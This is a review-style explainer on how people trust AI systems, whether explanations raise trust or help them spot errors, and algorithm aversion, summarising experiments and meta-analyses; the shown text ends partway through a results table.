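# Trust in AI systems, the role of explanation, and aversion to algorithms in moral decisions

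## What do trust, explanation and algorithm aversion mean, and how are they measured?

Researchers in psychology, engineering, computer science and law study trust in artificial intelligence. They examine when people depend on software that makes predictions, gives advice or makes decisions, and whether people are right to do so. Banks use such software to score loan applications, hospitals use it to read scans, and some courts use it to estimate whether a defendant will flee before trial. Researchers often call these systems algorithms, a word that covers anything from a short statistical formula to a large language model.

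Many people believe that users will trust an AI system more, and predict its behaviour better, if it comes with explanations. Many also believe that people do not want algorithms to make moral decisions, even when the outcome is good. Moral decisions here are those that can harm someone or limit a person's rights, freedoms or resources. Experimenters have tested both beliefs many times, but their results are hard to compare, partly because some studies use "trust" to mean an attitude and others an act, and partly because "algorithm aversion" now means something quite different from the finding it was coined to describe. Popular discussion also often confuses whether people trust a system with whether they have good reason to.

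### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

AI researchers take their definitions of trust mainly from two older papers, according to *Trust Us*, which compares them. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which is about people at work, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, in the expectation that they will do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control them. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which is about machines such as autopilots and ship navigation systems, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automatic, will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person stands to lose something.

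*Trust Us* classes the 1995 definition of trust as an intention to depend on another party, which a person forms by weighing the attitude of trust against the perceived risk. The definitions share a willingness to depend on something when there is a stake and the outcome is uncertain. A person can hold that attitude without ever acting on it.

Reliance is the act of following a system's advice or handing it a decision. Lee and See place trust and reliance in a sequence that runs from beliefs to attitude to intention to behaviour, and other factors can interfere before the last step. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. People can also rely on something they don't trust. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who cooperates with a distrusted colleague because a powerful manager would punish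 the colleague for any betrayal. Similarly, a bank clerk may follow software she distrusts because her employer requires it.

A system is trustworthy for a given task if people have good reason to depend on it for that task. Mayer and colleagues divided trustworthiness into ability (skill within a particular domain), benevolence (wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit) and integrity (keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable). For machines, Lee and See proposed the rough counterparts of performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that).

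For a program that scores loan applications, ability is how accurately it predicts who will repay, and integrity is whether applicants could accept the rules it uses to score them. Benevolence does not apply well, because Mayer and colleagues had in mind a trusted party with a will of its own, which a scoring program lacks. The question of benevolence applies instead to the bank, which chose what the program should predict and for whose benefit. The 1995 model treats all three qualities as perceived, so an applicant can mistakenly believe that a program has them all.

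Predictability, or how well a person can foresee what a system will do in a new case, is easy to mistake for trust. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always "shoots the messenger". Employees know exactly how the boss will react to bad news, so nobody volunteers it. An explanation could likewise make a system easier to predict and give people a reason to avoid it.

People can trust a machine more or less than its capabilities warrant. Lee and See call the first "overtrust" and the second "distrust". When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefits. Designers want appropriate reliance, in which people follow a system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

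### Five ways to explain a refused loan

An explanation is information about why a system produced a particular output or how it works in general. A loan decision can illustrate the differences between the main kinds. Suppose a bank gives applicants one point for every £1,000 of annual income, then subtracts two points for every £1,000 of existing debt and five for every payment missed in the past year. It lends to anyone with 10 points or more. An applicant who earns £32,000, owes £9,000 and has missed two payments scores 32 − 18 − 10 = 4, so the bank refuses the loan.

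| Kind of explanation | What the applicant might receive |
|---|---|
| Which inputs mattered | Income added 32 points; debt took off 18 and missed payments 10 |
| What change would have altered the result (a counterfactual) | With debts of £6,000 instead of £9,000, the bank would have approved the loan |
| Similar past cases | Three earlier borrowers had nearly the same income, debt and payment record, and two of them failed to repay |
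| A description of the whole model | The full scoring rule and the pass mark |
| A rationale in ordinary language | "Your debts are high for your income, and you have recently missed payments" |

These explanations give the applicant different information. An applicant who knows the whole rule can also work out the decision for a neighbour. The counterfactual identifies one of several changes that would have led to approval. A clean payment record would also have been enough (14 points), but one fewer missed payment would not (9 points). With past cases, the applicant has to guess which of the shared features counted. Real credit models are much more complicated than this one and can have hundreds of inputs whose effects depend on one another. Developers therefore have to estimate each input's contribution, and any description of the whole model short enough to read is a simplification.

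An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output. The ordinary-language rationale in the table is faithful. A sentence attributing the result to the applicant's short time in their current job would read just as smoothly but be false, because the rule doesn't use that information. A faithful explanation should not always increase trust. If the rule took off points for living in a poor neighbourhood, explaining it accurately would give many applicants a good reason to trust the bank less.

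### Where "algorithm aversion" and "algorithm appreciation" come from

Simple formulas have a long record of beating human judges at prediction. One analysis of 136 studies of human health and behaviour found that they were about 10% more accurate on average. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) investigated why people still so often prefer human judges.

In the first of five studies, 361 people played the part of a business-school admissions officer and forecast how well real students had done, using data from the students' applications. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Before the main task, one group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were, another saw the model's 15 forecasts and their accuracy, a third group did both, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would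 determine their bonus for ten more students, at one dollar for each forecast that came close enough.

People who had seen the model perform, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to bet on it. The model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, while participants' own forecasts earned $1.38. Average confidence in the model, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.04 among those who had not done the practice and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model. Seeing their own errors, which were larger, did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

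The same pattern appeared when the alternative was another person's forecasts, and in a task about airline traffic where the humans' errors were nearly twice the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of participants who saw both forecasters saw the model outperform the human. Even these participants bet on the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, and the difference was statistically clear in three of the four studies that allow the comparison.

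The original finding is about how people react to an algorithm's errors, but other authors soon cited it as proof that people dislike algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, objected that people in the 2015 studies who had no experience of either forecaster chose the model more often than the human. In their own first test of the general claim, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice of 163 pounds (the true figure was 164), and guessed again. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm and the rest that it came from other people. Both descriptions were true, because the figure was the average of 415 earlier guesses and averaging is a simple algorithm.

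Participants who were told the advice came from an algorithm moved, on average, 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice, compared with 30% for those told it came from other people. Logg and colleagues called this tendency to give more weight to advice because an algorithm produced it "algorithm appreciation". They found it again when people forecast the chart positions of songs and when they guessed whether one stranger would find another attractive. On average, 119 academics who were asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment expected the opposite. The effect weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts for a living gave less weight to algorithmic advice than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

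Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" in different ways. In *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021) collected more than twenty definitions from the literature, but they reserve the term for people who know that the algorithm is better and still reject it. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, also include weaker forms, such as preferring a human when nobody knows which performs better, and point out that only the strict form looks like a clear mistake. Studies of moral decisions extend the term to people who judge a decision less acceptable because an algorithm made it. Someone who thinks it is wrong for a program to decide a parole case may have no false beliefs about its accuracy, so the word "aversion" should not by itself suggest an error.

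It also matters what participants think an algorithm is. When Logg and colleagues asked 226 people to define an algorithm, 42% described mathematics, an equation or a calculation, and another 26% described a step-by-step procedure. Findings about algorithms understood this way may not apply to a chatbot that converses and gives reasons.

### From rating scales to money

The easiest measure to use is an attitude scale. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people how much confidence they had in the model, from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot), and trust questionnaires work in much the same way. Research on moral decisions relies heavily on permissibility ratings, in which participants rate how acceptable it is for an agent, such as a doctor or a computer program, to make a particular decision. Another method is to describe two deciders and ask participants which one they would prefer.

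Such a choice costs participants nothing unless the experimenter attaches money to it. Filiz and colleagues asked participants to run an imaginary business and provide its service through either an algorithm, which succeeded 70% of the time, or human experts, who succeeded 60% of the time. Participants received €4 if the service succeeded, so choosing the experts cost them 40 cents on average, the difference between expected payments of €2.80 and €2.40.

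Logg and colleagues used a finer-grained measure of reliance, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a person first estimates 100, receives advice of 160 and settles on 130. They moved 30 of a possible 60, so the weight is 30/60 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. Logg and colleagues counted moves away from the advice as 0 and moves beyond it as 1.

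In earlier research, people typically moved only 30 to 35% of the way from their own estimate towards the advice. When the adviser is one other person picked at random, moving halfway (a weight of 0.5) is generally best for accuracy, so most people give advice too little weight. But this weight measures only how far someone followed the advice, so moving halfway towards a terrible estimate gives the same 0.5 as moving halfway towards an excellent one.

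To compare effects across different scales, researchers often report Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores typically spread. In the photograph experiment, the averages differed by 0.15 and the standard deviation was about 0.36, which gives a d of 0.42. A common rule of thumb is that 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

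### Why attitudes and behaviour can disagree

Choices and weight of advice can give different results partly because a choice is all or nothing. A slight preference for the human can send every decision to the human, but might barely change the weight of advice. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, most people who rated their confidence in the model and the human equally still staked their bonus on the human. Seeing the model err also reduced bets on it by more than the drop in rated confidence could explain, which suggests either that the scale missed something or that people act on more than confidence.

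When people choose between an algorithm and themselves, their choice reflects their high opinion of their own judgement as well as their attitude to algorithms. Logg and colleagues therefore compared advice from an algorithm with advice from other people.

Stated preferences also do not always affect behaviour. In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) had people forecast world events. Participants said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, and in a second study they preferred a blend of the two to either alone. These preferences did not affect how much the advice persuaded them, which depended mainly on how far it was from their own estimate and how confident the adviser was. In two later experiments, reported in *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025), participants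 had to choose an adviser before receiving any advice. They tended to choose the blend when it was available, but then revised their forecasts no differently from people who had chosen another source.

Studies that measure trust differently can seem to contradict each other. Some forecasting studies found that people preferred algorithmic forecasts until they received feedback on accuracy, and human forecasts afterwards. Studies in which people extended a series of past values found the reverse. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, noticed that the first group of studies measured choices and the second measured advice-taking. When they used a choice measure with a series of past values, the conflict over the effect of feedback disappeared.

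Permissibility ratings are an even less direct measure of behaviour, because participants usually have nothing at stake and no advice to follow. A judge with a heavy caseload can believe it is unacceptable for a program to set a prison sentence and still look at the number it produces.

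## Do explanations make people trust an AI system more?

On average, people report slightly more trust in AI systems that come with explanations, but in some experiments explanations make no difference or reduce trust. Nearly all of this evidence comes from rating scales, so it concerns trust as an attitude.

### What the reviews found

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, used a meta-analysis to average the findings of 90 studies. They searched three databases for papers from 2017 to 2024 that mention both explainability and trust, found 1,305, and kept those that reported the statistics they needed. Most of the papers they kept were about conventional machine learning, such as decision trees and neural networks, rather than chatbots.

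Atf and Lewis report an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (0.194 elsewhere in the paper), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.174 to 0.218. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. They call the correlation "moderate" in their abstract and "weak" in their results. "Weak" is more accurate, because squaring the correlation shows that explainability accounts statistically for only about 4% of the variation in trust. In an experiment with two equal groups, the same correlation would correspond to a Cohen's d of about 0.4, close to the effect Logg and colleagues found when they told people that advice came from an algorithm.

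Results also differed a lot between studies. Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78% of this variation reflects real differences rather than chance, and that the true correlations have a variance of 0.009 (a standard deviation of about 0.095). If those correlations follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between roughly 0.01 and 0.38. The link between explainability and trust therefore ranges from almost none in some settings to fairly substantial in others.

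Atf and Lewis did not test which features of a study made the correlation stronger or weaker. They counted how many studies used each type of algorithm, explanation and interface, but did not compare the correlations between types, so a designer can't learn from their paper whether charts work better than words. They also list 30 of the 90 studies as measuring trust with interviews, observation and other qualitative methods, but do not explain how these studies yielded correlations.

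In a smaller review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, Rosenbacke (2024) screened 778 articles and found ten that measured how explanations affect practising clinicians' trust. Trust rose in five and did not change in three. In the other two, the result depended on the explanation.

That tally is a poor guide because the ten studies are uneven. One of the three that found no effect involved two physicians and was mainly meant to develop a measure of trust. One of the five positive studies did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured their trust. In another, 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust and about 10% disagreed, but such self-reports are weaker evidence than a comparison of people who did and did not see explanations. The largest experiment, with 223 physicians reading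 X-rays, found that marking the relevant part of the image had little or no effect on trust.

The review also describes physicians and pharmacists who tried out explanations for a cancer-treatment tool. They liked the explanations in principle but doubted their accuracy, and they skipped any that seemed complex, redundant or irrelevant to the case. Several said they would be reluctant to use such a tool because some of its decisions took so much effort to understand. Rosenbacke concludes that complex or contradictory explanations can undermine trust, and that clear, concise ones relevant to clinical practice are most likely to increase it.

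### Correlation and cause

Atf and Lewis write that explainability "does indeed bolster trust", but their correlation cannot establish this. They do not separate experiments, which give explanations to some people at random, from surveys, which ask the same people how explainable a system seems and how much they trust it. Rosenbacke's review includes one such survey, in which 295 physicians in Taiwan were more inclined to trust AI if they found its results easier to understand. People who like technology or have used an especially accurate system might give high ratings on both questions.

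Trust can also affect how people use explanations. In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants could consult an AI system's verdict, its explanations and the underlying evidence. Those who trusted the system more made more use of its explanations, and those who trusted it less made more use of the evidence. Distrust led one participant to check the evidence: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Similarly, people who already trust a system may be more willing to accept its explanations.

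*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) questions, on theoretical grounds, the assumption in most of the literature that people trust what they understand. It argues that people may also need trust because explanation is difficult. For example, a patient who could follow every step of a diagnosis would have less need to take it on trust.

Random assignment deals with most of these problems because it makes people who see explanations similar, on average, to those who don't. All but a few of the experiments below use it. They also give some evidence on why an explanation might raise trust, which matters because some of the possible reasons have little to do with whether the explanation is true.

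### Four routes from explanation to trust

The applicant whom the bank refused in the earlier example might trust the scoring program more after an explanation for at least four reasons.

| Route | What the applicant might think | What the route predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The people who built this know what they are doing | Signs of accuracy raise trust, and clumsy explanations lower it |
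| Individual attention | The bank looked at my own case | Details of the person's case work better than a general description |
| Fair process | The bank treats everyone by the same rule | Explanations matter most to people who get bad news, and describing the procedure is enough |
| Fluency | That sounds reasonable | Long, smooth explanations raise trust even if they contain little information |

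Several of these can operate at once, and a single sentence from the bank might trigger all four. Experimenters can separate them only by varying what the explanation contains or who receives it.

### Explaining a disappointing grade

*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) reports an early test in an online course where students graded one another's essays. An algorithm combined the peers' grades and corrected for graders who were harsh, lenient or unreliable. The 103 students had also graded their own essays, which showed what grade they expected. Kizilcec randomly assigned them to see only the final grade, the grade and a description of the correction procedure, or all of that plus the peers' original grades and the adjustments. Students then answered questions that Kizilcec combined into a trust score from 0 to 6.

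| What the student saw | Average trust, grade about as expected | Average trust, grade lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Grade, procedure and peers' original grades | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Across all the students, the amount of information made no reliable difference to trust. It mattered only for those who got a lower grade than they expected. Among them, a description of the procedure removed the loss of trust, and adding the peers' grades brought that loss back.

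This pattern fits the fair-process route. It counts against the individual-attention route, because the disappointed students who received the most detail about their own case trusted the system least. Kizilcec suggests that the extra figures either confused them or drew their attention back to the result.

However, the six groups had only about 17 students each on average. The trust score also averaged four questions about how well students understood the calculation, how fair and accurate they thought the grading was, and how much they trusted their peers. An explanation that only made the calculation clearer would raise this score even if trust stayed the same. The description of the procedure also told students that the algorithm adjusted for harsh markers, so it was partly an argument that the grade was fair.

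A decade later, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, looked again at what happens when a system defies people's expectations. They asked 218 people to rate six job applicants with the help of an algorithm that scored each applicant's suitability. Three scores were about right and three were much too low. Average trust was 2.97 out of 5 for the accurate scores and 2.53 for the inaccurate ones. In the statistical analysis, how far the scores departed from what participants expected accounted for the whole difference.

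Half the participants also saw bar charts showing how features such as work experience and English skills had affected each score. The charts increased people's sense that they understood the algorithm, from 2.58 to 3.04 out of 5. They did not increase stated trust or the algorithm's perceived competence, or restore trust when the scores were wrong, but they did lead people to stay closer to the wrong scores.

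Disappointed expectations reduced trust in both experiments, but an explanation restored it only in the online course. This may be because the students were reading a judgment of their own work and had reason to care whether the process was fair, whereas Hunsicker and colleagues' participants were assessing strangers.

### Explanations without content

If fluency is enough, an explanation should work even when it tells people nothing. In a classic experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the researcher had only a few pages to copy, 60% agreed when given no reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. Almost as many, 93%, agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information.

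Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the same idea on software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people used a mock-up of a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother. Ten saw no explanations and ten saw real ones, which described how the app calculated calories and nutrients. The other ten saw empty ("placebic") explanations, such as a request for the mother's age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account".

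Participants rated their trust in the algorithm and its recommendations at a median of 3 out of 5 with no explanation, 4 with empty explanations and 5 with real ones. On the other questions about trust in the app's information and advice, the median answer was 4 with both empty and real explanations. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad the app recommended for lunch, while four people in each of the other groups did.

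This was a suggestive pilot with ten people per group, all with a background in IT, and Eiband and colleagues did not test the differences for statistical significance. The supposedly empty explanations also had some content. One included a promise of "the best result" from the recommended meal, and people who chose the salad may have been responding to that promise. Some of them said they had wanted the best possible result for the mother.

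Larger recent experiments support the placebo effect only in part. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, taught 189 people when to start claiming a US Social Security pension. Participants found empty explanations just as satisfying as useful ones, though only the useful ones improved their results in a later test. Satisfaction is not the same as trust, but the finding shows that people's ratings can depend very little on content. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) reports a chess experiment in which people again rated empty and useful explanations about equally. The empty ones were not significantly more satisfying than no explanation, so the similar ratings are weak evidence for a placebo effect.

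The effect of an explanation may also depend on who seems to be giving it. Shymanski and colleagues describe an experiment by Bingjie Liu in which empty explanations increased trust when people thought a human had given them, but not when they thought a machine had. If that holds generally, the result from the photocopier queue may not apply well to software.

Bad explanations can also lower people's opinion of a system. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) had people use an image classifier whose explanations either did or did not make sense to a human. When the explanations were weak, participants significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy. They seem to have taken a poor explanation as a sign of a poor system, as the competence route predicts. An explanation that visibly fails to fit the picture is harder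 to overlook than a vague phrase in a diet app.

### Longer answers from chatbots

Chatbots can produce fluent reasons for almost any answer, right or wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people how likely it was that a language model had answered a question correctly. Participants saw the model's answer and explanation, but not the probability the model assigned to the answer.

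To test the effect of length, the researchers showed 179 of these people answers in three forms: with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), with a short one (24 to 34 words), and with only a statement of certainty, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Short explanations produced more confidence than statements of certainty alone, and long explanations produced the most.

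The extra confidence did not come with better judgement. The researchers measured this by how often a person would give a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would score 50%. People scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, a difference small enough to be chance.

A short explanation adds reasons as well as words to a bare statement, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of fluency. Comparing short and long explanations is a better test, although long ones can also contain more reasons. Wording had a strong separate effect, and people were much less confident in an answer when the model expressed doubt. Steyvers and colleagues measured confidence in single answers, which is closer to a judgement of competence than to trust as a whole. They used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of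 GPT-4o, all now old, and chose questions of varied difficulty, of which the models answered only 50 to 63% correctly. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the experiment gives no reason to think longer explanations impress their readers less.

Citations may work in a similar way. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people scrutinise chatbots' answers, cites earlier experimental work in which citations increased trust even when they gave the answer little support.

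The newer *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) measured trust directly. The researchers showed 128 people seven of the charts and images that data scientists use to explain a model's predictions. Participants rated all seven twice, once without text and once with an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol, in randomised order. The text raised participants' average trust in the model's prediction from 3.76 to 4.01 out of 5, and their sense of understanding from 3.61 to 3.96. People with the least experience of such charts gained the most. Text about a single prediction helped no more than text about the model as a whole. This again doesn't support the idea that individual attention matters, though none of the predictions was about the participants.

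In a statistical analysis, felt understanding accounted for nearly all of the gain in trust (0.24 of 0.26 points). But Truss and colleagues did not vary understanding separately. People rated understanding and trust together after each chart, so a good general impression of the text could have raised both. The text could also have raised trust by making the system seem competent. The researchers had told GPT-5.6 Sol to mention accuracy improvements where the figures were available, and when it explained a system for finding faulty circuit boards, it wrote that the highlighted images had helped inspectors catch 93% of defects instead of 82%.

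### Comparing answers with and without explanations

Participants in the experiments by Truss and colleagues and by Hunsicker and colleagues felt they understood more, but only Truss and colleagues' participants reported more trust. The study designs may partly explain this difference. Truss and colleagues showed each participant every chart both with and without text, so participants could compare the two, whereas Hunsicker and colleagues showed each participant one version throughout.

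*Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) reports a similar contrast for language models. People tended to trust an answer whatever type of explanation came with it, but when they ranked several answers side by side, they trusted those with explanations more. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), trust scores rose after people saw explanations given as rules, pictures or ordinary language. For rules, the average total rose from 56.4 to 59.9. Because the study compared scores before and after, some of the rise could come from practice with the system.

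The format made more difference in *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), which measured reliance instead of ratings. Participants saw counterfactual explanations that gave either one value that would have changed the result or a range of such values. For the bank's applicant, a range would be "debts of £6,000 or less". Only ranges significantly increased reliance compared with no explanation, and only when people could see all the relevant information about the case.

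Outside experiments, people rarely see the same output with and without an explanation, so studies that let them compare the two may exaggerate how much trust an explanation adds in ordinary use. Most of these experiments also measured trust within minutes of people reading the explanation, when they had little experience of how well the system performed. The results show that explanations can modestly raise stated trust at that early stage, but not whether the system deserves that trust.

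## Do explanations help people predict a system and spot its mistakes?

Explanations sometimes help people predict what an AI system will do, but people who can predict a system do not reliably notice its mistakes. On average, people who get explanations with an AI's advice make only slightly better decisions than people who get the advice alone. The clearest exceptions are tasks where an explanation lets people check the answer quickly.

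### Asking people to forecast the output

In a prediction test, participants study explanations of a system's outputs and then predict its output on new cases. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the system's output, even when that output is wrong. In the loan example, someone who has read why the bank refused one applicant might have to predict whether it would lend to the applicant's neighbour. Researchers call this forward simulation. In counterfactual simulation, participants see a case, the output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an altered version of that case, such as the same applicant with no missed payments.

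In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran both kinds of test and fixed some weaknesses of earlier ones. In several previous experiments, people had to predict the output for the same cases that the explanations covered, and an explanation can give the answer away. Hase and Bansal tested people on different cases. They also made sure the models were wrong half the time, so participants couldn't do well just by working out the true answer.

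The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each student predicted a model's outputs before and after seeing one of five types of explanation. Without explanations, students correctly predicted the model's output about 63% of the time for reviews and 71% for incomes.

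Explanations that estimated how far each input had pushed the output up or down (a method called LIME) raised people's accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 20. Explanations that showed a similar known case raised accuracy on altered cases by 9.5 points (about 1 to 18). No other type clearly helped. Even these two gains are uncertain, because the main results include 20 comparisons and about one of those would look significant by chance.

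A true explanation can be useless for prediction. In one case, the model had rated a review of "a bittersweet film" as positive, and according to one explanation, the word "bittersweet" was enough to produce that rating. People then had to predict the model's rating of an altered review, in which "teary" replaced "bittersweet". The explanation covered only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it didn't help here. People who had seen explanations of various types got only 7 of 13 predictions right for this case.

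The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". These ratings did not predict whether they would forecast the output correctly, although the study was too small to rule out a modest link. A combination of four types of explanation got some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve the students' forecasts. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) cites a similar result for a system that answers questions about pictures. Highlighting parts of the image did not help people predict the system's answers.

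### Better prediction, worse correction

A much larger set of experiments found that explanations clearly helped people predict a system, but also had an unexpected drawback. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people in four experiments to estimate New York apartment prices using a simple formula. Some participants saw the formula, and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two facts about each apartment (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Every participant saw the same apartments and predicted prices, so only the presentation of the formula differed.

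The first experiment had 1,250 participants, some of whom were given no model. The others guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the two-fact formula guessed the model's predictions best, and those who saw the eight-fact formula guessed them worst, so showing people how a model works does not by itself make it predictable.

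On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-fact formula followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box. Both groups would have done better, on average, by accepting their model's predictions.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula had the information to work this out, but they corrected the prediction less than people who could not see it. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

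In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, so in the fourth experiment they warned some participants about it. People who saw the formula without the warning again corrected the model's error less, but those who also saw the warning did about as well as everyone else.

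The fourth experiment's result supports the distraction account. In the earlier experiments, people guessed the model's prediction before giving their own estimates. Those who guessed well had just written down a figure that was too high, which could have pulled their own estimates upwards. The fourth experiment left out this guess, so the guess cannot explain its result. However, all four experiments used one formula, one neighbourhood and a few strange apartments, and the participants were not property experts.

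### How accuracy can rise while judgement gets worse

Accuracy alone cannot show whether people have learned to spot mistakes. Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions with advice from an AI that is right on 80 of them. Overruling wrong advice always gives the right answer, because there are only two options.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI when it is right (80 cases) | 64 (80%) | 76 (95%) |
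| Follows the AI when it is wrong (20 cases) | 12 (60%) | 18 (90%) |
| Correct answers | 64 + 8 = 72 | 76 + 2 = 78 |
| Gap between following right and wrong advice | 20 points | 5 points |

With explanations, the person's score rises from 72 to 78, but they now follow wrong advice almost as often as right advice. Someone who always followed the AI without reading anything would score 80.

The person scores higher with explanations only because they overrule the AI less often. Without explanations, they overrule it 24 times and are right 8 times. With explanations, they overrule it 6 times and are right twice. Either way, they are right one time in three, so for every mistake they correct, they change two right answers to wrong ones, and overruling the AI less often raises their score.

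If the AI were right only half the time and the person followed right and wrong advice at the same rates as in the table, explanations would lower accuracy from 60% to 52.5%. At these rates, explanations raise accuracy only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time.

People can disagree about whether this person's reliance has improved. Under the usual definition of appropriate reliance, the results are mixed, since the person rejects correct advice less often but accepts wrong advice more often. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to this definition because it judges reliance by outcomes. They imagine two identical loan applications for which an AI gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so following the advice counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told the applications apart.

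Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by whether people follow the AI when they can expect it to do better than they would. By this standard, someone who cannot pick out the AI's mistakes should follow it every time, and the explanations moved the person in the table closer to doing so. A short note that the AI is right 80% of the time could justify the same behavior without explaining any of its answers.

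### What the pooled experiments show

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI). The studies measured how often people made correct decisions in classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is fake. Haag left out prediction tests, so the results don't show whether explanations help people predict what a system will do.

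In comparisons involving 7,706 participants, adding explanations to AI advice improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference. AI advice and explanations together improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations over no help, so most of the benefit seems to come from the advice.

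Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study for weaknesses that could bias its result, such as unclear random assignment or selective reporting. The gain was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, but only 0.05 in those with a low risk, which could easily have been chance. When Haag excluded the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07, and its confidence interval included zero.

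The average gain from explanations has changed little as evidence has accumulated. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) covered only nine articles and estimated the gain over AI advice alone at 0.07, with an interval of −0.15 to 0.30, so it could not rule out a moderate benefit or a small harm. Haag's larger collection makes a moderate average benefit unlikely.

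Choosing a different type of explanation does not seem to solve the problem. Haag estimated the gain at 0.11 for explanations that show which inputs mattered, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but the differences between types were not statistically significant. Some individual studies found larger benefits or harms. Because Haag measured only accuracy, even the average gain could come from people following a good system more often, as in the worked example.

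### Explanations, sources and contradictions in chatbot answers

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers without being asked. These reasons support the answer but don't necessarily describe how the model reached it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how such reasons affect how much people rely on the answers in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 American adults eight hard factual questions each, along with answers presented as coming from a fictional language model called Theta. They prepared the answers using ChatGPT and Perplexity, and made half of them wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

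| What Theta's answer included | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

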